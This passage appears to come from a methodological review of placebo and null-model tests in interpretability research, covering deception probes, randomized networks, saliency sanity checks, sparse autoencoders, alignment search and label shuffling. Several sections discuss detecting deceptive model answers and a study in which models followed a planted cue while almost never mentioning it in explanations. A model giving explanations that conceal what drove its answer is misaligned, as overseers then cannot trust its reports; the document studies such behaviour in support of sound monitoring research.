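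Another design keeps the surface features of deception and removes the deception. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two published deception probes on sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line. None of these is deceptive, but the probes often flagged them.

Even a probe that passes all of these tests may detect something the model never uses, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. To claim that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and counting how many deceptive answers remain. The obvious placebo is to remove a random direction instead, but this can be too weak a comparison.

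Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models almost never mentioned it when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue at all. In one model, altering a direction that encoded the cue shifted the predictions during the explanation more than altering a random direction with matching geometry did, in all three repeats. But altering a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue had named, and a comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed this.

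Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish use. The explanation may depend on the cue through a different layer, or through a pattern that no single direction captures. Most failed placebo tests likewise remove a piece of evidence for a claim without proving the claim false.

A team that wants to monitor a model in deployment may not care whether the model uses the direction. As Gupta and colleagues note, the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for steering it, so a failed steering experiment does not make a detector useless. The team has to worry more about how rare deception is. Suppose the probe catches 92% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 8% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 92 deceptive ones and about 8,000 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.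 Running the probe on conversations known to be honest would reveal the false alarms before release. Measuring how many deceptive answers the probe misses also requires positive controls, here examples of known deception that resemble what the model might do in real use.

### Where the three placebo types fit

Placebo populations, outcomes and treatments each have a counterpart in interpretability, but the fit is loose.

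A randomized network serves as a placebo population because, like the dead salmon, it is a subject in which the effect cannot exist. But the units in the invented study are answers, and randomizing the network changes only how those answers become activations. Honest conversations are a more literal placebo population because the answers themselves are different.

For a placebo test to be informative, the placebo analysis must be biased whenever the main analysis is. The randomized network also does poorly on this condition. It has no concept of deception, but it also represents the instruction to deceive much less clearly than the trained network does. Randomizing the weights can therefore remove the bias along with the effect, so a biased probe can pass the test.

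Shuffled or meaningless labels correspond to a placebo outcome, since the label is what the probe predicts. But the activations do not cause the label. In the invented study, the instruction to deceive influences both. Shuffling removes the label's association with every possible confounder, so it can reveal chance and overfitting but not confounding. The Ukrainian study checked whether television reception predicted the share of Russian speakers. A closer match to that test would be to check whether the probe's score predicts something that deception should not affect, such as the topic of the question. If the score predicts topic, the deceptive and honest questions may have differed in topic.

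A fake concept or a random direction corresponds to a placebo treatment. The analogy is closer than for the other two types when researchers steer a model or remove a direction, because they intervene themselves and can choose directions at random, which nobody could do with Russian transmitters. But a random direction usually has some effect, so researchers have to match the size of the disturbance and count only the effect beyond the placebo's. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this to a vision model in which researchers switch off one block of layers at a time. Its placebos keep the size and position of the disturbance but remove its relation to what the block computed.

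Matching the size takes some care because two directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts, as Eftekharizadeh found. When researchers remove a direction, the change depends on how much of the activation lies along it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, very little of a typical activation lies along a random direction, so removing one may barely change the activation.

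Some tests fit more than one type, as Eggers and colleagues acknowledge for their own field, but the type matters less than whether the placebo can reproduce the flaw the researcher is worried about. Eggers and colleagues criticise a common test in studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the exam mark needed for a scholarship. The test repeats the comparison at fake cutoffs, but the usual worry is that people manipulate which side of the real cutoff they end up on, and they have no reason to do so at a fake one. Random directions have the same weakness as placebos if the worry is that a "deception" direction actually represents the instruction to deceive. A hundred random directions can show that the direction is unusual, but not whether deception or the instruction to deceive makes it so.

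### Queries, admissible explanations and errors

Méloux and colleagues offer a general way to write down an interpretability claim. It has three parts: the queries that the explanation should answer, the set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. If *q* is a query drawn from a distribution *μ*, and *D* measures the distance between the network's true answer and the answer that an explanation *e* gives, then the expected error of *e* is

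*L*(*e*) = average over *q* from *μ* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer of *e* to *q*).

The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest *L*(*e*).

For the invented probe, each query is "given these activations at layer 20, is the answer deceptive?" The admissible explanations are all classifiers of the form *w·h + b*, and the error is the share of wrong labels, which is 8% on the test answers. Testing the claim that the model *uses* deception requires other queries, such as "what would the model have answered without this direction?", and the probe's 92% accuracy was not measured on those.

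Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such a claim can go wrong:

- Estimation error comes from limited data and arbitrary choices. The 92% might rest on 50 answers, or on the best of 80 layers.
- Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits poorly. The layer might represent bluffing and flattery in such different ways that no single direction covers both.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. "Deception" and "an instruction to deceive" do so in the invented data.
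- A mismatch between estimand and claim means that the researcher measured one quantity and made a claim about another, for instance by reporting the probe's accuracy as proof that the model uses the concept.

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to address, and Méloux and colleagues consider it the deepest of the four problems. They illustrate it with a tiny network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher who switches off *B* finds that *A* alone reproduces the output, and may conclude that *A* is the mechanism. Another researcher can conclude the same about *B* by switching off *A*. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple.

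More queries help. If the researchers force *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the real network outputs 1. The explanation that contains only *B* predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both parts. A comparison with randomized networks would not have settled this, because an explanation can fit the real network perfectly, beat the results from any number of randomized networks, and still have an equally good rival.

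### Null models and the questions they answer

Méloux and colleagues list several null models and ask researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights randomized, same architecture | Could the architecture and the input text produce this result without any training? |
| Layers randomized, trained embeddings kept | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
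| One block of layers randomized | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on these particular axes? |
| Partly trained network | At what point in training does the result appear? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method find this much if the labels were unrelated to the activations? |
| Permuted inputs, such as words in scrambled order | Does the result depend on how the input is arranged? |

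Most of these placebos are easy to create, because a researcher can rotate activations, shuffle labels or randomize one block without retraining the model. Social scientists can seldom create a placebo this way and usually have to look for one among existing states or elections.

A null model can also be useless for a particular claim. A random rotation of the activation space preserves every distance and angle, so a linear probe refitted afterward will normally do as well as before. This null therefore cannot test the 92% figure. It could test a claim that a single neuron represents deception, because the rotation mixes that neuron with all the others.

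A network with random layers can also have real capabilities. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that networks learned arithmetic and recall tasks when the researchers trained only the embeddings and left everything else random. A null model that keeps the trained embeddings may therefore be more capable than it seems, and beating it is stronger evidence than beating one with random embeddings.

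The choice of placebo can reverse a test's result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) measured how well written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features predict which texts activate them. Trained and randomized networks had scores much closer to each other than to those of a trained network given random noise in place of its token embeddings. Researchers who used only the noise as a placebo would probably have reported a pass.

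### What beating a random network shows

Suppose the company fits its probe on 100 copies of the model with random weights, and the best of them reaches 84%. The trained model ranks first of 101, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. In Fisher's tea experiment, such a number had a clear meaning because the order of the cups was chosen at random from 70 possible orders. But the trained network was not chosen at random from the 101. The test rejects the hypothesis that its weights were drawn from the same distribution as the copies' weights, which nobody believed, because the trained network can hold a conversation and the copies produce gibberish.

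The comparison is still useful because it shows that 92% is higher than random networks of this design score, so the architecture and the wording of the answers do not fully explain the result. But the trained network represents grammar, topics, tone and instructions better than the copies do, and any of these differences could account for the extra eight points. The p-value is not the probability that the company is wrong about deception.

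The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference. If all 100 copies had scored between 90.5% and 91.5%, the trained network would still have ranked first with the same p-value, even though the difference was only about one point. Researchers therefore need to report the difference as well as the rank.

If the copies also reach 92%, the trained network may still have a concept of deception. As with the film reviews, the words alone may be enough for a probe to predict the label on any network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a more useful test would use a property that a linear probe cannot read from the words themselves.

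They call removing dead-salmon results "a low bar". A more demanding comparison would keep the effects of training and change only the property being tested. Von Klinski and colleagues come much closer to this in an experiment that puts true and false answers after the same prompt. The network, the prompt and the question all stay the same, so a probe that uses only the prompt can do no better than guess.

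## Testing on a network with randomized weights

Comparison with a random network may be an easy test to pass, but researchers can run it with almost any interpretability tool and without writing new test examples. Critics have also spent years looking for its faults, mostly in work on image classifiers, and several of those faults carry over to language models.

### The procedure and what each version preserves

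The researcher runs the analysis on the trained network and records the test statistic. They then repeat the whole analysis, including any fitting and choice of layer, on many copies of the network with random weights. If the main result comes from the best of 12 layers, each copy's result must also come from the best of 12. Otherwise the trained network has 12 chances to score well by luck, while each copy has only one. The p-value comes from the trained network's rank among the copies, and the difference between its score and their average measures how much training added to the score.

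Random weights can be drawn from the distribution that training started from, but training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and three colleagues therefore gave each random matrix the same mean and variance as the trained one. On several measures, the resulting random networks were closer to the trained network than the network's own starting weights were. A researcher who compares only with the starting weights may credit training with a difference that comes from the scale of the weights.

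Researchers can also randomize only part of the network, or leave the weights alone and disturb something else.

| Version | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | The architecture, and the identity of each word |
| All weights redrawn with each matrix's original mean and variance | The same, plus the scale of the trained weights |
| Layers redrawn, embeddings kept | Whatever the embeddings learned about individual words |
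| Layers redrawn one after another from the output down (cascading) | The trained layers that the procedure has not yet reached |
| One layer or block redrawn | The rest of the network, including any path around that block |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations |
| Early training checkpoint | Everything the network had learned by that point |
| Trained weights, with a new random embedding each time a word occurs | The trained layers, without the identity of words |

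In cascading randomization, a sharp drop at one step suggests that the result depends on the layer randomized at that step. An early checkpoint is the closest match for a claim about something a model learns late, because the checkpoint may already write fluent text, but the developer must have saved one. Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers often use for this kind of work, includes the weights from before the first training step.

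### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied weight randomization to several ways of computing a saliency map. If *S* is the network's score for a class and *x* is the image, the simplest map is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. The other maps modify it:

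- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one, then multiplies by each pixel's difference from the blank.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image) and gives a coarser map.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.
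- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

They mainly tested Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the map at each step with the original. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps barely changed, even after all the weights had been randomized. An engineer who used either of these two methods to debug the classifier would have seen much the same map from a network with random weights.

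Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomization. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute value, the maps before and after randomization were still similar. When they kept the sign, which shows whether a pixel counts for or against the class, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

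In a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w·x*, the gradient is *w*, so random weights turn the gradient map into white noise. Gradient × input gives *wᵢxᵢ* for pixel *i*, which is zero wherever the pixel is zero. For a white digit on a black background, this map will have the shape of the digit whatever the weights are.

The maps from guided backpropagation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this kind of resemblance to the convolutional design. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active. Those ReLUs all behave alike across a patch of plain sky, but the pattern changes where the sky meets a roof, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

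Later work partly supported these conclusions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods and found that every one that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to randomization.

### Faults in the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that two maps can look alike for a good reason. If the only thing in an image is a handwritten digit, a faithful map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and so might a faithful map of a random one. They describe the choice of task as a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. They propose to average over tasks *t*:

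effect of training on the map of *x* = Σₜ [map from network trained on *t* − map from random network] × Pr(*t* | *x*).

Adebayo and colleagues used only ordinary tasks, in which the labelled object usually fills the picture. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which trained and random networks should attend to different things. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso while the random network's maps highlighted both halves, so both methods passed the test.

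They judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, though doing so is safer when the right answer is known. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it is informative about ordinary photographs, where its maps still hardly change when the weights are randomized.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. The test rewards maps that change a lot, and noise changes completely every time. One common measure of similarity between maps *A* and *B*, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

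(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. A map of pure static would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient maps an unfair advantage over smoother ones.

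Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on trained networks. They blurred the 30 patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. The score fell further with guided backpropagation than with the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomization test. This result does not rule out that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector, because an edge detector might also do well on an occlusion test if the classifier relies on edges.

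Their other criticism is that the cascade, which randomizes from the top, leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. Any part of the image that those layers do not respond to therefore stays irrelevant, whatever happens above. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but the activations in one group are ten times as large. By a theorem in the paper, if random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the weaker group's contribution will match or exceed it only about 3% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore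 hardly change, but the test would give it a worse score for that.

They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. To deal with noise, one of their versions averages each map over 50 slightly disturbed copies of the image before comparing. The other drops the comparison of maps and measures how disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

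score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained),

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A faithful method should have a positive score because a random network has nothing orderly to show. Static has high entropy both before and after randomization, so it no longer earns a high score. They also recommend randomizing from the input upwards, or all at once, so that intact lower layers cannot carry information through.

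The repairs changed the rankings. Under the entropy version, guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient. Hedström and colleagues scored each version's reliability by whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Across 16 settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. The entropy version scored higher in 12 of the 16, though often by less than the variation between runs. In some settings, the entropy version ranked GradCAM below a map of random values.

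All the methods they tested changed at least a little under randomization, so a test that gives only a yes or no, as Binder and colleagues advise, excludes none of them. Researchers still use the test to compare methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the similarity between maps from trained and fully randomized networks, averaged over 565 images. It has to set the similarity to zero by convention for two methods whose maps from the random network were completely blank.

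### Probes on 100 random networks

Probes avoid some of these difficulties because a researcher can compare two accuracies without judging how similar two pictures are. In three experiments, Méloux and colleagues fitted probes to a trained network and to 100 randomized copies of it.

The first experiment extended the earlier work on film reviews and the untrained BERT to 1,000 sentences. A probe for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but its performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the copies with randomized weights. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger study might find a real difference there.

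The second experiment used probes to label each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The trained network's accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, which earlier researchers had also found to be best for this task. Only those layers beat the copies with randomized weights, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label.

Random networks do this well because, as with the film reviews, they preserve word identity. Each of BERT's embeddings is a list of 768 numbers, and two random lists of that length are nearly at right angles, so different words remain easy to tell apart. Skip connections then carry each embedding to later layers, along with whatever the random layers add.

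For sentiment, the probe reads the average of the activations over a sentence's *n* tokens. Because the probe is linear, its output is

*w·*(*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n* + *b* = (*w·h*₁ + … + *w·h*ₙ)/*n* + *b*.

If each *h* depends mainly on its own token, the probe gives every word a score and averages the scores. Counting favourable and unfavourable words classifies film reviews fairly well without any understanding of sentences.

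Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the gain over the random copies as the quantity of interest. If a probe gets 85% on a trained network, 80% on the random copies and 50% by guessing, training accounts for five of the 35 points above guessing. When the copies reach 90%, training can add at most ten points, so the comparison has little power on a task that can nearly be solved from single words.

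Their third experiment tested a more ambitious claim, that language models contain a map of the world. They ran place names through Pythia-160m, a small language model, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probes predict. They randomized the layers of the 100 copies but kept the trained embeddings.

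The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. After the random layers, this fell to about 0.38, presumably because those layers mix in irrelevant material. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. This need not be a large difference in *R*², because the standard deviation here measures how much the random copies differ from one another, which is very little. If it were 0.004, for example, 25 standard deviations would be a difference of 0.1.

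A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited its layers with geographical information that was mostly present in the embeddings. But the embeddings are also trained, and Pythia's must have picked up facts such as Lyon being near Grenoble from the training text. Because this null model randomizes only the layers, it tests whether they improve the representation of space, which they do modestly. Testing whether training put geography into the model at all would require randomizing the embeddings too. The probe would then probably do much worse, because it would have to locate places it was not trained on from arbitrary vectors.

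### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues ran a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on activations from each trained model, from its randomized copies, and from the trained model when every occurrence of a word was given a new random embedding.

Their main measure was an automated score for how well a feature can be described. A language model describes the feature, then uses that description to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones where the feature was active. An AUROC of 0.5 means that its judgments were no better than chance. They sampled 100 features from each SAE.

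On Pythia-6.9b, the largest model tested, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped at most layers, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored near 0.5. Several measures of how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations were also similar for trained and randomized networks. A team that reported a high average score for an SAE trained on Pythia-6.9b would have gotten a similar score from a randomized network, which cannot write a sentence.

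They did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the randomized ones, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. Entropy is zero if a feature is active on a single token and higher if its activity is spread over many. In the trained networks, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but in the randomized networks it stayed low. Most features in the randomized networks seem to detect one word or a few, so they are easy to describe and get high scores. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, though, since the version with inconsistent embeddings had consistently high entropy and almost nothing to interpret.

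An SAE may find features in a random network because those features are already present in language. Suppose each embedding is a sum of a few features out of many, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list that is mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still recover them. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which explanation matters more.

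Trained and randomized networks do not always give similar results. In the smallest models, the randomized networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Another group found that SAEs were considerably better at extracting the structure of chess games from a trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

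*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, followed this up with a wider range of measures on one layer of Pythia-1B. Some of them distinguished the trained network from the random one well. One starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it learns gender along with profession. The researcher deletes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and checks how well the classifier then identifies professions in a balanced set. SAEs from the trained network did much better on this than SAEs from the random one. They also did better when a probe could use only a few features to classify texts. Probes that used the activations without an SAE scored 94% on the trained network and 84% on the random one.

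The description scores, however, were only slightly higher for the trained network. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from the earlier ones partly because they used a different scoring task, detection, in which the model picks out the passages that activate a feature. But Heap and colleagues had also tried detection and found similar overlap. Both groups agree that description scores are a poor way to tell a trained network from a random one, and that tests based on a known concept do better.

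One result in *SAEBench* went the wrong way. The random network scored higher on a measure of how selectively deleting one class's features harms the probe for that class. The measure counts the change in each probe's accuracy, and probes on the random network started from a much lower accuracy, so the two scores are not comparable. A test statistic needs to mean the same thing on the null model as on the real one. The usual check on whether an SAE preserves a model's predictions fails this requirement too, because a random network's predictions are poor with or without the SAE. (A different placebo leaves the network alone and randomizes parts of the SAE itself.)

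### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Some interpretability researchers go further and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a method for testing this. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, then tries to find where in the activations each variable is stored.

One example task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", but "She does not own a poodle" does not imply "She does not own a dog". An algorithm for this task could use one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first noun is a kind of the second. If there is a negation, the algorithm reverses the answer that the nouns alone would give.

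An interchange intervention tests whether the network stores the negation variable in a certain part of its activations:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as the pair without "not", and on a source input, such as the pair with "not".
2. Take the part of the source's activations that supposedly stores negation and put it in place of the same part of the base's activations.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation.
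4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give with the negation variable switched. In this case the answer should change from "follows" to "does not follow".

The share of such swaps with the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

A network rarely stores a variable in a separate set of neurons, so the researcher needs an alignment map φ, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The researcher makes the swap in those coordinates, then uses the inverse of φ to convert the result back. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, φ is a rotation trained to maximize IIA while the network's weights stay fixed.

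Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. In their experiments, flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA on randomly initialized networks. One of the tasks was hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of objects and the correct answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither.

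The proof requires, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. A random network can easily meet this condition. A flexible enough φ can then determine the input objects from the activations, compare them, and store "matched" or "mismatched" in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse of φ only has to return some set of activations that the remaining layers turn into the predicted answer. This means φ carries out all the algorithm's steps, and the network supplies little more than activations that identify the input.

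Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem resembles a statement about overfitting. But the maps in their experiments also worked on test data not used to fit them, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the problem that the random network exposes.

A rotation has much less freedom. It preserves all distances and angles, so it can pick out a variable that already has its own direction in the network, but it cannot create the variable "matched" by comparing two objects. Weiming Sheng's 2026 post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tests whether this restriction is enough protection. Sheng repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment on a version of BERT trained for the negation task, with a rotation at layer 9 and 256 of its 768 dimensions available to swap. The IIA was 0.952 in the best of three runs and 0.872 in the worst. On a BERT with random weights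 it was 0.393, and even lower with fewer dimensions.

Sheng gives 0.5 as the chance level, so 0.39 is a strangely low score for a procedure designed to maximize the score. This is probably because the random network gives nearly the same answer to every input, which the scoring penalizes. The network's F1, a measure of accuracy on the task itself, was 0.333, the value a constant answer would produce when F1 is averaged over two equally common classes. If so, the random BERT failed partly because its output barely changes with the input, and a random network whose output varied more would be a more demanding placebo.

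Sheng's cascading test partly answers this, because it keeps the trained layers below the ones it randomizes.

| Randomized part | F1 on the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

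The IIA drops most when randomization reaches the layers around the swap, as expected if DAS depends on learned structure there. But with layer 11 randomized, the IIA is still 0.682 even though the network can no longer do the task. An IIA somewhat above chance is therefore weak evidence that a network carries out the algorithm.

Sheng used only one random network for each setting, and a single placebo cannot give a p-value below 0.5. More random networks probably wouldn't close the gap between 0.87 and 0.39, but they would show how much random networks vary. A rotation can also give misleading results. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks for hierarchical equality, the IIA rose to 0.64 as they widened the hidden layer to 256 times the width of the input. A wider layer gives the search more directions to choose from, so the random network needs to be the same width as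 the trained one.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different classes of map and different tasks. A high IIA can be evidence about the network when the map is a rotation, but may not be when the map is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

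It remains unclear whether that belief is justified. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. Researchers have searched large models mainly with linear tools, which would tend to miss a non-linear variable. If a model represented its recognition of a test non-linearly, a rotation could fail to find it, and a map flexible enough to find it might also appear to find it in a random network.

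## Shuffling the labels

A researcher can also randomize the labels instead of the network. The trained network's activations stay the same, but the labels no longer correspond to the property that the probe is supposed to detect.

### The permutation test for a probe

The test has five steps:

1. Fit the probe to the real labels, choosing the layer and any settings by the usual method, and score it on held-out examples.
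2. Shuffle the labels at random among the examples.
3. Repeat all of step 1 with the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer.
4. Record the held-out score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *B* times and count the *k* shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied this test to a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, which had asked for clarification instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts about conflicting values. The probe predicted these responses from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. With 8,192 activations and only 100 examples, it could fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels were. On held-out prompts, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) peaked at 0.866. None of 200 shuffles scored as high, so the p-value was 1/201, about 0.005.

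As with random networks, choosing the best layer for the real labels but not for each shuffle would give the real labels more chances to score well by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) indicates how large this effect can be. It fitted probes for correctness on medical questions to four models and four styles of writing. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer in each of the 16 combinations averaged about 0.56, and the highest reached 0.622. The real scores of 0.71 to 0.77 are well above all of these. But a real best-layer score of 0.60 would look respectable next to 0.488, even though shuffled labels sometimes score that high.

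Researchers also have to repeat less obvious choices after each shuffle. For example, they often build cross-validation folds so that each has the same mix of labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) points out that such folds depend on the labels, so researchers have to rebuild them too.

The probe also has to be refitted to each shuffled dataset. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) shuffled the labels but kept the original probe's scores, and partly for this reason made no claims about significance. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested a similar shortcut in simulations. A bootstrap test that resampled the examples but kept the fitted probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

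Refitting thousands of probes can be slow, but Braun avoids most of the work by using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Its held-out predictions are Π*y*, where *y* is the list of labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations and the penalty. The researcher computes Π once for each layer, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. This works only if the penalty stays fixed, because choosing it from the labels would change Π with every shuffle.

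### When dialogues share a template

Suppose a team writes 200 dialogues from 20 templates, ten dialogues from each. Ten templates are deceptive and ten are honest. The team trains a deception probe on eight dialogues from each template and tests it on the other two. The probe memorizes which templates are labeled "deceptive" and gets all 40 test dialogues right without learning anything about deception.

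The team then shuffles the 200 labels freely, 199 times. Each template now has a mixture of labels, so recognizing the template no longer helps the probe. Scores on the shuffled labels centre on about 50% and almost never reach 80%. The p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, and the team concludes that the probe has found something.

If the team shuffles whole templates instead, all ten dialogues from a template get the same new label. The probe memorizes these labels too and scores 100% every time. All 199 placebo results match the real one, so the p-value is 200/200, or 1. As with pupils in classrooms, free shuffling treats the dialogues as exchangeable when only the templates are.

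The team should also keep templates whole when it divides the data, so that the probe is tested on templates it has never seen. It still has to shuffle the labels by template. Suppose the probe now gets 140 of the 200 dialogues right and makes the same prediction for every dialogue from the same template. It has then got 14 of 20 templates right, and coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A free shuffle would count this as 140 correct guesses out of 200, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is below one in ten million.

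Leaks between related examples can raise or lower a score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because the training data contained siblings of the test items. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in near-identical pairs with opposite labels. After a random split, many test examples had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data, and a probe at one layer scored 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised the score to 0.56. Sometimes grouping makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC of probes for errors by at most 0.003. Researchers can't know which case applies without trying a grouped split.

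*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes two kinds of grouped shuffling: whole-block exchangeability, where groups trade places as units, and within-block exchangeability, where shuffling happens only inside each group. If every template had an honest and a deceptive version, the team could shuffle the labels within each template. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, had 144 training prompts from 18 scenarios, with four possible labels. In each of 1,000 permutations, they drew one relabelling for each scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts (for example, changing every "favors" to "challenges"), and refitted the classifier.

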